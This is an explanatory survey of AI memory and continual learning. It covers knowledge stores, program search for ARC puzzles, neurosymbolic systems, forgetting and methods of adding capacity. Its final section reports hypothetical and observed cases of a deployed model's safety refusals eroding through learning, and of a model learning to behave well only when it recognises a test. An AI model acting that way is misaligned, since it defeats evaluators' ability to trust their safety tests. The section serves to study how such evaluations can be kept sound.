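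Drexler wants machines to read from and write to a shared store of QNRs, so that knowledge accumulates as human knowledge does in libraries. The machines would also compare and merge entries. If one entry for a patient is "lung infection" and another is "bacterial infection", a system could combine them into "bacterial lung infection", and it could mark a conflict if a third entry described the same infection as "viral". Symbolic programs do this by matching symbols exactly, but Drexler would use degrees of similarity between embeddings.

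The 2022 post gives several reasons to expect or want such systems:

- **Scaling.** Language models store facts inefficiently. Researchers had extracted the first 824 digits of pi from one, and Drexler finds it implausible that adjusting a trillion parameters is the best way to record the 824th. He would keep detailed knowledge in a store, and common sense and frequently used skills in the network.
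- **Single events.** A person can remember a journal article after reading it once. A system with a store can also learn from a single event, by writing one entry.
- **Correction.** If each concept or rule has its own entry, fixing a mistake is like editing a statement. Many agents can then use the corrected entry, whatever their own experiences and rewards have been.
- **Interpretability.** Entries with separate meanings and explicit links should be easier to understand than weights. In the worst case Drexler considers plausible, people could tell that an entry was about stars rather than molecules, but not what it said about them.

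The RETRO result supports the first argument, but RETRO's store contained text, so the result is evidence for stores in general and not for QNRs. The argument about correction has a gap, because Drexler also suggests in the post that a network could absorb knowledge from the store for everyday use instead of constantly consulting the store. Editing the store would leave the copy in the weights unchanged, and agents could go on using the old fact.

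### Opaque computation and drifting meanings

One commenter on *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* doubted that the format would make a system much easier to understand. An unconstrained network will probably learn complicated representations that people cannot follow. If it performs just as well when developers force it to record its knowledge in simple, readable graphs, the commenter infers that the complexity has only moved into the parts of the system they did not constrain. This becomes harder to prevent as training methods become more powerful.

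Drexler replied that where knowledge ends up depends on how developers distribute computing power, information and storage capacity. He expects many systems for different tasks, such as driving or managing a factory, and rejects the idea of one agent that does everything. Each system would have enough resources for its task but not orders of magnitude more. The systems could contain opaque networks for acting and conversing, while most general knowledge stayed in the shared store.

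A small network has less room for a hidden second model of the world. But the reply depends on developers knowing how much capacity a task needs, which is difficult in an open domain. A network able to read the store and hold a fluent conversation may already have considerable spare capacity. The commenter's argument is also not a proof, because a network is less likely to learn its own version of knowledge that it can easily look up.

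Another commenter pointed out that *drift* is missing from both the post and the 2021 summary. Words change their meanings as knowledge grows, and neural representations change too. This is a practical problem for a store of embeddings. Suppose an old network gives "infection" the embedding (1, 0), and a retrained one gives it (0, 1). A query about infections embedded by the new network then has zero similarity to every entry stored under the old embedding, although each network may work well on its own.

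When the model changes, developers can recompute the embeddings if they kept the original text, but not if machines wrote the entries directly as vectors. They could also train a translator between the old and new embeddings, at the risk of introducing errors. A text store can remain usable after a complete change of model, which is a strong practical argument for storing knowledge as text.

Drexler developed the proposal further in *Large Knowledge Models* (2025). Current systems reconstruct the meaning of a passage every time they read it, and he argues that putting knowledge back into words also loses some of that meaning. He would instead store bundles of embeddings with references to their sources. *LLMs and Beyond* adds that vector databases handle named entities and their relationships poorly, so it pairs them with graph databases. Source references would help with drift, since a new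 model could reread the originals.

### Giving a model vectors instead of text

Researchers have since built parts of this design. *KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) stores facts as vectors that a language model can read without a separate search. Each fact starts as a triple of a name, a property and a value, such as (aspirin, maximum dose, 4 grams). A sentence encoder converts "the maximum dose of aspirin" into a key vector and "4 grams" into a value vector. A learned linear map then adjusts both vectors to fit each attention layer of the language model. Each layer includes them in the sums in its attention formula, as if each fact were one extra token.

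Question tokens can attend to the facts, but the facts do not attend to one another, so the method needs much less computation than pasting all the facts into the input. With 10,000 facts of 20 tokens each and a question of 50 tokens, ordinary attention compares roughly 200,000 tokens with one another, or about 40 billion pairs. Wang and colleagues' method compares about 50 × 10,050, or half a million pairs. They fitted more than 10,000 facts into an eight-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, and report results comparable to putting the facts in the input as text.

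Changing a fact requires recomputing only that fact's vectors, so this store can be edited in the way Drexler wanted. However, the model only reads from the store, and the store has no links between facts, so the model's own layers must connect them when a question combines two facts.

Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?*, tested a memory stored as a graph. As a simulated robot walked through houses, the graph recorded the rooms, the objects in each room, how the objects were placed, and when the robot first and last saw them. A vision-language model then answered 800 multiple-choice questions about 200 routes. It was given a blank image, so everything it knew about a route had to come from the graph.

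Writing the graph out as text raised overall accuracy from 64.8% to 75.9%, and raised accuracy on questions about the order of events and the rooms visited by 30.1 percentage points. Embeddings of the same graph helped much less. A standard method averages the nodes into one vector and lets the model attend to individual nodes only after its last layer. It added 1.6 points, which is within the noise. Giving each node its own place in the input added 8.3 points on the route questions.

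Accuracy alone could not show whether the model was using the graph, so Garg and colleagues also gave it the graph of a different route. When the model had only the node embeddings, this swap lowered its accuracy on the route questions by 6.5 points, so it had been using them. When it also had the text, swapping the graph changed 12 of the 800 answers, while repeating the evaluation without a swap changed 9 to 12. Swapping the text lowered accuracy by 16.4 points, which indicates that the model used the text and ignored the embeddings when it had both.

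The comparison is biased towards text, because the model had already learned to read from enormous amounts of text, while the graph encoder started from scratch and trained on 5,000 routes. The experiment therefore shows that text is the better way to give this existing model a memory, but it does not show what a model trained on graphs from the start could do. It also bears on the dispute over opaque computation, because a model might not rely on a store that its designers supply, and they can check whether it does by swapping the contents.

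### Why short programs can extrapolate

A store can also hold programs, which can apply to inputs far from any example. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to copy binary numbers. The training numbers, such as 0010 and 1010, are all even, so they all end in 0. The network copies new even numbers correctly, but it typically turns 1111 into 1110, and extra layers did not help. The unit for the last digit was trained only to output 0, and what the other units learn doesn't carry over to it because each output unit has its own weights.

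The program "return the input" is correct for numbers of any length. The program x · x is correct for every x, unlike a ReLU network fitted to x² on a few small numbers. Marcus says that Flash Fill, the Microsoft Excel feature that infers a text-editing program from a few examples, does far better than neural networks in many such cases.

But the even numbers also fit the program "return the input with its last digit set to 0". Choosing the shorter program is an inductive bias, and it would be wrong if the intended task were to round down to an even number. This kind of extrapolation doesn't require a program, since a network that applied the same weights at every digit would have a similar bias and could also solve the task.

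A short program that fits the examples is more likely to be correct than a long one, because fewer short programs exist that could fit by chance. Suppose a program is a sequence of steps, each chosen from 20 operations. There are then 20³ = 8,000 three-step programs. If a wrong program has a 1% chance of matching each example, independently of the others, one in a million wrong programs will match three examples. The expected number of wrong programs that match all three is about 0.008 among three-step programs and about 10 million among ten-step programs. A three-step program that fits is therefore probably the true rule, provided the true rule has three steps.

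It is optimistic to assume that the examples are independent. The rules "sort the letters" and "reverse the letters" both turn CBA into ABC, so repeating that example would never distinguish them. The input BCA would, because sorting gives ABC and reversing gives ACB. The variety of the examples matters as well as their number, as it does in compositional generalisation.

Finding the program is the main difficulty, because each extra step multiplies the number of candidates by 20:

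| Steps | Programs | Time to try all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.008 seconds |
| 6 | 64 million | About a minute |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 4 months |
| 12 | 4,000 trillion | 130 years |

### DreamCoder and a growing library

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, makes this search shorter by learning from earlier solutions. It repeats three stages:

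1. **Solving.** It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, starting with those that a neural network considers most likely.
2. **Abstracting.** It looks for pieces that recur in the solutions and adds useful ones to its library as new operations. A piece is useful if it makes the library and the solutions shorter in total.
3. **Training.** It combines library operations at random and runs the resulting programs to create practice tasks. It then trains the network to predict programs from tasks, using these and the tasks it has already solved.

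Suppose a sequence of three operations occurs three times in a nine-step program. Without the library, there are 20 operations to choose from at each step, which gives 20⁹, or about 500 billion, candidate programs. If the sequence is added as a 21st operation, the program has only three steps, and there are 21³ = 9,261 candidates. But each addition also widens the search. With 200 operations there are 8 million three-step programs, so DreamCoder has to be selective about what it adds.

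The network shortens the search by suggesting likely operations. If it gives each correct operation in a ten-step program a probability of one half, a program sampled from its suggestions is right about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in 10 trillion for uniform guessing. The network is learned, so it may give poor suggestions on unfamiliar tasks. These lengthen the search before they reduce accuracy, because the system still checks each program against the examples.

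DreamCoder can learn useful concepts that nobody wrote into it. Starting from basic arithmetic and list operations, it built operations on vectors and used them to express formulas from physics. But everything in its library is a combination of the operations it started with. If a grid puzzle depends on whether a shape is closed, and the starting operations can only recolour or move single cells, the test for a closed shape may be expressible only as a program too long for the search to find. Choosing good starting operations therefore requires some knowledge of the tasks to come.

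### Language models that write programs for ARC

A language model that writes Python can replace both the small set of operations and the specialised network. Python can express any computation, and a model trained on a lot of code tends to propose plausible programs. For an ARC puzzle, the system gives the model the example grids and prompts it for programs that turn each input into its output. It runs the programs on the examples and either discards those that fail or returns the most promising failures to the model for revision. It then applies a successful program to the test grid. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt used this approach with GPT-4o, generating about 8,000 programs per puzzle, and solved about 50% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

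Two systems from 2025 used xAI's Grok 4. Eric Pang's system kept a library of programs from earlier puzzles, an idea it took from DreamCoder, and offered the best of them to the model as starting points. Jeremy Berman had used Python in an earlier system but now had the model write and revise instructions in English, because he found many ARC-AGI-2 rules awkward to express in code. The ARC Prize Foundation's tests gave these results:

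| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 alone | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Pang | 77.1% | 26.0% |
| Berman | 79.6% | 29.4% |

Both systems improved on the same model working alone, so writing, testing and revising candidates helped. The system using English did slightly better, but the two systems also searched in different ways, so the result does not show that English is better. English can state rules that depend on judgement, such as "extend the pattern in the most natural way", but a model has to carry them out and may make mistakes that a Python interpreter would not.

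General models such as Claude Opus 5 have since overtaken these scores on ARC-AGI-1, so high accuracy there no longer requires a separate search over programs. A model that reasons at length can propose a rule and check it against the examples within its written reasoning. A program still has advantages, because people can inspect it and it can apply the same rule to a thousand more grids with almost no computation.

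### Neural perception with symbolic rules

Program search tests complete rules against examples. *Neurosymbolic* systems more generally combine neural networks with explicit rules, solvers or logic. In a standard example, a network reads pictures of handwritten digits and a symbolic program adds them. Suppose the network gives the first digit a 90% chance of being 3 and a 10% chance of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 4 and a 20% chance of being 9. If the readings are independent, the program calculates:

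- P(sum = 7) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%
- P(sum = 12) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%
- P(sum = 17) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

If the correct sum is 7, training can raise the probability of the digits that produce it, even though nobody has labelled the individual pictures.

The rule for adding columns and carrying is the same for numbers of any length, so a system that uses it should be able to generalise to longer numbers. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, cite a system that did this better than purely neural ones and also generalised better from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Another system, Neural Logic Machines, generalised from small to larger instances of sorting and graph problems. Marra and colleagues call these results encouraging but note that they come from structured settings, where the rules are known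 to apply. Even in those settings, perception errors limit accuracy. A network that reads each digit correctly 99% of the time reads all 20 digits of two ten-digit numbers correctly only 82% of the time.

Explicit rules can also block an action that violates a requirement, whereas a penalty during training only makes the violation less likely. This guarantee holds only if the symbols have their intended meanings. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require stopping, the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, and the car will still stop. If developers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights, the vehicle could hit a pedestrian without breaking its rules.

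This is a *reasoning shortcut*. As in CoinRun, the training data fit an unintended meaning as well as the intended one. In an extreme case, a network that is given three pictures of digits, and trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third, can satisfy the rule by classifying every picture as 0. Labeling some of the intermediate concepts directly rules out many shortcuts, but it takes extra work and requires a suitable list of concepts.

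Computation also limits symbolic methods. Ten pictures of digits have 10 billion possible readings, and in the worst case the time needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of symbols. Marra and colleagues argue that symbolic methods can still scale, because many problems have structure that makes the calculation much shorter. Some methods also compute upper and lower bounds on a probability and narrow them until time runs out. If the probability that a plan is safe must exceed 90%, a system can stop once the lower bound passes 90%.

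In an open domain, the list of concepts is the harder limit to overcome. A programmer can add the symbol "delivery robot" to a driving system in a minute, along with a rule about how much room to leave. But the rule has no effect until the network can recognise delivery robots, and if its existing features are not enough for that, it has to learn new ones.

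## Models that change or grow after training

If a driving system lacks the features to recognise delivery robots, developers can train its existing weights further or add new ones. Changing the existing weights may erase old abilities. New weights take up memory, and the system needs a way to select when to use them.

| Method | Existing weights | Number of parameters | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|
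| In-context learning | Fixed | Fixed | Only while the material is in the input |
| Test-time training | Fixed or changed briefly | Often grows briefly | Usually for one task |
| Continued training | Changed | Fixed | Until later training overwrites it |
| Added units or adapters | Usually fixed | Grows | Yes |
| Nonparametric Bayesian models | Changed | Grows | Yes |

### Clusters that multiply with the data

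A *nonparametric* model is one whose number of parameters can grow with the data. A Bayesian model that sorts items into clusters can do this with the *Chinese restaurant process*, named after an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables, where newcomers prefer crowded ones. If the model has already sorted n items, the next item joins a cluster of m members with probability m/(n + α) and opens a new cluster with probability α/(n + α). The number α controls how readily new clusters appear. With α = 1, the expected number of clusters after 1,000 items is

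1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5,

and after 10,000 items it is about 9.8.

The model multiplies these probabilities by how well the item fits each cluster. Suppose it has sorted 1,000 insects, 400 of them into one cluster. The next specimen's measurements have a probability density of 0.00001 under that cluster and 0.01 under the broad distribution used for new clusters. The existing cluster scores 400 × 0.00001 = 0.004 and a new cluster scores 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, so if no other cluster fits, the odds favour a new one by 2.5 to 1. The classifier with 54 fixed outputs could not add a class. The new cluster has no name, though, and the model can only find it if the measurements distinguish the new species from the old ones.

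The Chinese restaurant process can add clusters as data arrive, but it is still exchangeable. With α = 1, the probability that items 1 and 2 share a cluster and item 3 is alone is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so is the probability that items 1 and 3 share a cluster and item 2 is alone. By de Finetti's theorem, the model therefore assumes the data are i.i.d. draws from one unknown distribution with infinitely many clusters, so growth alone does not remove the i.i.d. assumption. After 1,000 items, the prior probability that the next item starts a new cluster is 1/1,001, even if the stream has just warmed and new species are arriving every week. Versions that let clusters appear and fade over time need a further assumption about how the world changes.

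### In-context learning as a growing memory

In-context learning leaves every weight fixed, but the attention layers behind it also partly resemble nonparametric models. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) identify the weighted average that each layer computes as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts an unknown value by averaging the values of similar examples. Each new input token adds a key and a value to the layer's memory, so the memory grows while the number of weights stays the same.

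The fixed weights limit what this memory can do, because they compute the keys and queries. If they give two kinds of insect nearly the same key, more examples of each will not help that layer tell them apart. A whole transformer is also more complicated than one averaging step. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) notes that in-context learning does not always behave like a standard learning algorithm.

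The model loses what it picks up this way when the input is gone. Behrouz and colleagues compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. The input also has a limited length. An assistant that handles 50,000 tokens a day would fill a two-million-token window in 40 days, after which it would have to summarise or drop some of the text.

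### Training on a single puzzle

*Test-time training* adjusts weights for the task at hand. Akyürek and colleagues applied it to ARC puzzles, which give two to seven example pairs of grids. For each puzzle, the method has five steps:

1. It hides the output of one example pair and uses the other pairs as demonstrations, which produces a practice question with a known answer. It repeats this for every pair.
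2. It creates more practice questions by reordering the demonstrations and by rotating, reflecting or recolouring all the grids in the same way.
3. It trains a small *adapter*, a set of extra weights, on the practice questions and leaves the original weights alone.
4. It answers the real question in several rotated and reflected versions, reverses the transformations, and chooses the two most popular answers by vote.
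5. It returns to the original model for the next puzzle.

A puzzle with four example pairs gives 4 practice questions, and the demonstrations in each can be ordered in 6 ways. Applying all 8 rotations and reflections of a square brings the total to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 questions.

The adapter uses *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has only a few columns and A has as many rows as B has columns. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072.

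On 80 puzzles, test-time training raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 5% to 29%. The model solved 55% fewer puzzles without the transformations, and 38% fewer when each practice item was an input and output with no demonstrations. Training therefore worked best when it improved the model's ability to learn from its context. An eight-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on the full public validation set. Combining it with program synthesis raised this to 61.9%, about the same as an average person.

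The transformations rely on knowledge about ARC, since a puzzle's rule usually still holds after the puzzle is rotated or recoloured. Akyürek and colleagues also trained the models on synthetic puzzles beforehand. But even without such transformations, test-time training raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of reasoning tasks.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) predicted that test-time training would become the main way for language models to improve on tasks outside their pretraining. Newer general models have probably made both test-time training and program search unnecessary for high accuracy on ARC-AGI-1. Behrouz and colleagues class test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the model learns is lost once the context is gone. Resetting the model for each puzzle protects its old abilities but prevents it from building on the puzzles it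 has solved.

### How new training erases old abilities

For the changes to last, training has to continue from the changed weights. This further training can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights equal 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). Developers then train it to output 3 for (1, 0). The error on this new example depends only on w₁, so gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now outputs 4 for the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, so the model had enough capacity, but training did not find them because the new example contains no information about the old one. Training on i.i.d. examples corrects such errors because old kinds of example keep appearing, which they do not in a stream that moves from one task to the next.

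Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic interference in 1989 by teaching a network sums involving 1, then sums involving 2. The network soon lost nearly all of the first set, although a network trained on both sets together could learn them.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, survey the main remedies, each of which would have a different effect on the two-weight model:

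- *Replay* mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. With both examples present, the model can reach 3 and −1.
- *Gradient projection* allows only changes that do not interfere with old outputs. The model must lower w₂ by as much as it raises w₁, which also leads to 3 and −1.
- *Regularisation* penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. If the penalty (w₁ − 1)² counts as much as the new squared error, w₁ stops at 2 and the model is wrong by 1 on both inputs.
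- *Added capacity* gives the new task its own weights. A third weight of 2, active only for the new task, solves both.

Elastic weight consolidation, a form of regularisation, estimates the importance of each weight to earlier tasks separately, so it cannot detect when changing two weights together would be harmless.

A model that adds capacity for a new task needs a signal that the task has begun, and the input may not contain one. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) points out that under concept shift, no fixed function of the input can fit both the old and the new domain if the input does not show which domain it comes from. If one user wants newsletters and another considers the same newsletters spam, the filter needs either the user's identity or stored examples of that user's choices.

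Large language models also forget. One study in Hou and colleagues' survey found that continued instruction training damaged knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and that the damage was greater in larger models, across sizes from one to seven billion parameters. Another found that part of the apparent forgetting was a recoverable loss of the ability to apply knowledge to the task, and that freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this loss. Replay can work well at scale too. Researchers trained models of up to ten billion parameters on new text with almost no loss of performance on the old text by repeating a small amount of it and raising the learning rate again at the start of the new training.

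### When a network stops learning

A network may also lose the ability to learn anything new, called *loss of plasticity*. One cause involves ReLU units, which output zero whenever wx + b is negative. If training makes wx + b negative for every input, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect the error, so gradient descent stops adjusting them. Other causes include very large weights and units that duplicate each other.

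Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this loss on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring a network to distinguish two classes of ImageNet pictures. They measured accuracy on each new task just after training on it, so forgetting could not explain a decline. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. Regularly resetting a small number of little-used units to random starting weights kept the network able to learn.

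Some remedies for forgetting are less attractive when a network must learn many tasks in sequence. A penalty that protects the weights used by each old task leaves fewer weights free to change for the next one. Resetting units frees weights to change, but may erase a rarely used ability that depends on those units. Adding units avoids this conflict between keeping old abilities and learning new ones, if there is enough memory and compute for the network to keep growing.

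### Networks that add units

*Progressive networks*, an early example, freeze the network for each finished task and add a new one that can use the features of the old ones. If every task adds a network of the same size, 100 tasks require 100 times the original number of weights, plus the connections between networks. Adapters also add weights for each task, but far fewer.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, train added weights to turn in-context learning into lasting knowledge. Given a document, a language model writes questions the document might help answer, then answers them with the document in view. A copy of the model that doesn't see the document is trained to match both the answers and the original model's internal activations, and only the added weights change. In one version, these weights are low-rank changes to existing matrices. In the other, they form new units in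 the feed-forward layers.

They measure success with two ratios. The *consolidation rate* is the share of the document's benefit that remains after the update, when the model no longer has the document. If accuracy is 20% without the document, 80% with it, and 74% without it after the update, the rate is (74 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 90%. The *retention rate* is performance on unrelated questions as a share of its original level. After 50 successive factual edits to a 14-billion-parameter model, the version with new units had a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%.

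These results are good, but 50 edits are few compared with what an assistant might encounter in a week of use. The method also preserves only what the model can already do with the document in its input, so it doesn't help with a new procedure if the model cannot follow the description.

*PEAM* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a Minecraft agent separate adapters for crafting, gathering and combat skills, so training one adapter cannot change another. On 11 long tasks, each tried three times, the agent succeeded in 23 of 33 trials, compared with 18 for an agent that retrieves stored skills and 16 for one with a single shared adapter. It used about 4,600 tokens per task, while the retrieval agent used 31,200.

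The agent uses far fewer tokens, but the evidence that it succeeds more often is weak. Guo and colleagues report a significant difference from the retrieval agent, yet even if their agent had succeeded in every trial where the two differed, an exact two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The three categories were also fixed in advance, so an unfamiliar kind of skill would have no adapter of its own.

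### Nested Learning and Hope

Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, change how often different weights learn. In a standard transformer in use, attention adapts to every token and the feed-forward layers never adapt. Nested Learning, their general framework, treats these as two extremes and fills in the range between them. Their *continuum memory system* replaces one feed-forward block with a chain of blocks, each with its own update interval. A block with interval C adds up its gradients over C tokens and then changes its weights,

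θ ← θ − Σ η ∇L(θ; x),

where η sets the size of the step and L is the loss, for example the error in predicting the next token. Over 8,192 tokens, a block with an interval of 512 changes 16 times and one with an interval of 2,048 changes four times.

The fast blocks adapt quickly, while the slower ones retain older knowledge and may still contain what a fast block has overwritten. In some designs, training also links the blocks' starting weights, so that this knowledge can return to the fast block. The protection is only partial, because the slow blocks also change and can forget. In one variant, the fast blocks are reset to their starting weights at the end of each context.

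*Hope*, their full model, combines this chain with a smaller memory that adjusts how it learns as it processes input. The memory's update rule first weakens what it stored under a similar key, which suits text because neighbouring tokens are strongly related. Behrouz and colleagues describe the rule as capturing dependence between examples without the i.i.d. assumption. This property of the update does not bound the model's errors after the distribution changes.

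Their most direct test of forgetting used two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang. They adapted a pretrained Llama 3 model so that its feed-forward blocks updated at different intervals, had it learn both languages from material in its input, and tested its translations into English. Ordinary in-context learning worked when each language was learned separately, but did much worse when one was learned after the other. With three additional memory levels, the adapted model was almost as accurate as in-context learning had been on each language alone.

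Behrouz and colleagues also trained Hope from scratch. At 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for a transformer and 56.8 for Titans, an earlier design of theirs. Transformers remained better at finding details in a text, scoring 67.3 on one such test compared with Hope's 41.9. Removing the continuum memory system from Hope lowered its accuracy on reasoning tests only from 58.1% to 57.3%, so most of its advantage on ordinary benchmarks came from other parts. Using different update speeds looks promising, but these models are far smaller than the leading ones and a stream of two languages is short, so the results do not show that a model could learn this way for years.

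### Some forgetting is useful

A system in a changing world should forget some facts. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, tested whether models do this, using 909 artificial histories of users whose jobs, routines and meals changed over several years. They asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model about facts while these were valid, and again after they had expired, when the right answer was "Unknown". The best standard continual-learning method recalled 82% of the valid facts but never answered "Unknown" for an expired one.

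Their alternative stores each fact in two of the 32 columns of an adapter. After t days, each column retains a fraction e^(−t/τ) of its stored signal. After 25 days, 37% remains if τ = 25, and 98% remains if τ = 1,600. A separate adapter learns to answer "Unknown" when the signal is weak. With ideal routing of facts to columns, this system recalled 68% of valid facts and recognised 59% of expired ones. Facts still interfere with each other because 32 columns give only 496 possible pairs, and a new fact can change the fading rate of an old one.

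The same need to choose what to keep arises in industry. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) describes how fixed models become unsuitable as industrial processes change, while continuously updated models forget. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding defects in manufactured products, shows that results depend on the structure of the task stream as well as the detector, so a method that does well on one sequence of products may do worse on another. Its public datasets omit changes such as new inspection hardware and evolving quality standards.

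Engineers at Bosch have used retrieval to handle changing maintenance knowledge. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a system that represents questions and maintenance documents as graphs and finds the most relevant records. The system handled 10,664 interactions over eight months on one active production line. This is stronger evidence of practical use than a benchmark score, but it cannot show how well the system would work over years of new products.

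Revising stored material can also cause forgetting. *ESCROW* (2026) studied an agent that repeatedly revises a bank of material using feedback from a real business. Over four rounds, its score on old cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7 because later revisions brought back problems that earlier ones had fixed. When the system applied replay to revisions instead of gradient steps, by keeping the solved cases and checking each revision against them, the score stayed near 0.84, with no substantial loss on new cases.

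### A major obstacle or a nearly solved problem?

In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with him. Anthropic head Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

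Patel argues that human employees are valuable because they learn on the job. Someone who has worked in an office for six months has learned from many small corrections, most of which nobody wrote down. A model with fixed weights can keep notes, but notes do not give it a skill that it cannot carry out from a description. By contrast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that language models would transform the world even without continual learning.

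Progress in 2026 supports Mowshowitz's claim. On ARC-AGI-3, better management of the input accounted for 37 points of GPT-6 Astra's score, which suggests that a system can adapt substantially during a task without lasting changes to its weights. But an ARC-AGI-3 game is much shorter than a job, so this result does not rebut Patel's argument.

Douglas's prediction had not visibly come true by October 2026. In a survey published that month, *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that most deployed systems still supply new information as text, which the model has to process again for each use. Storing knowledge in the weights avoids this repeated processing, but Zhoubian and colleagues list drift and instability among the main risks of updating weights by optimisation during use.

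Methods such as those of Zhang and colleagues let a model absorb dozens of facts with little damage. Learning a job would require thousands of updates of uncertain quality, often with no one to identify the mistaken ones. The 2026 experiments do not cover this, so it is premature to call the problem "nearly solved". The obstacle is smaller, though, for work that a model can do from good notes. A fair test would give two assistants the same six months of work, let only one update its weights, and compare them on the seventh month's tasks.

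### Testing a model that keeps learning

The guarantee from a held-out test applies only to the weights that were tested, so it doesn't cover the network after those weights change.

Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, it learns from its users that many of those who object to a refusal turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so it gradually refuses less often. The original report on its refusals is then out of date, even though no one has attacked the assistant.

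The example is hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible because the same weights support both safe behaviour and other abilities. Hou and colleagues cite the TRACE benchmark, in which training on a sequence of new tasks weakened models' safety alignment as well as their general abilities. In January 2026, Oxford AIGI judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models, so this was still a future problem for them.

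Developers could test every version, and by the union bound, 10,000 examples are enough to test 1,000 versions at once with a margin of 0.023 at 95% confidence, provided the test results never influence the updates. But developers test in order to reject or repair bad versions. Each such decision makes the test set part of the training process, so they would then need fresh examples. Oxford AIGI adds that a model that learns from all its interactions may also learn from the evaluation, and come to behave well only when it recognises a test.

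Oxford AIGI also proposes limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before it must be tested again. Comparing the two versions' answers is a better measure of drift than comparing their weights, because a small change in weights can have a large effect on some inputs. If the versions answer at most 1% of a set of requests differently, their error rates on that set can differ by at most one percentage point, and measuring the disagreement requires no labels. However, an average over ordinary requests is almost useless for detecting rare dangers. If one request in a million seeks help with a weapon, a model could start to answer all of them and still agree with the tested version on 99.9999% of requests. Evaluators would have to test such requests separately, and they can do so only for dangers they have thought of.

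Oxford AIGI also suggests logging updates and separating stable components from those that learn. Removable adapters would make this separation practical, since deleting an adapter restores the model that evaluators tested. The model and adapter still need to be tested together, because an adapter can change which requests the model refuses without altering the original weights. An agent with frozen weights and a growing file of notes also needs to be tested with its notes. These are easier to inspect and delete, but a test with an empty file does not establish how the agent will behave after six months of writing in it.
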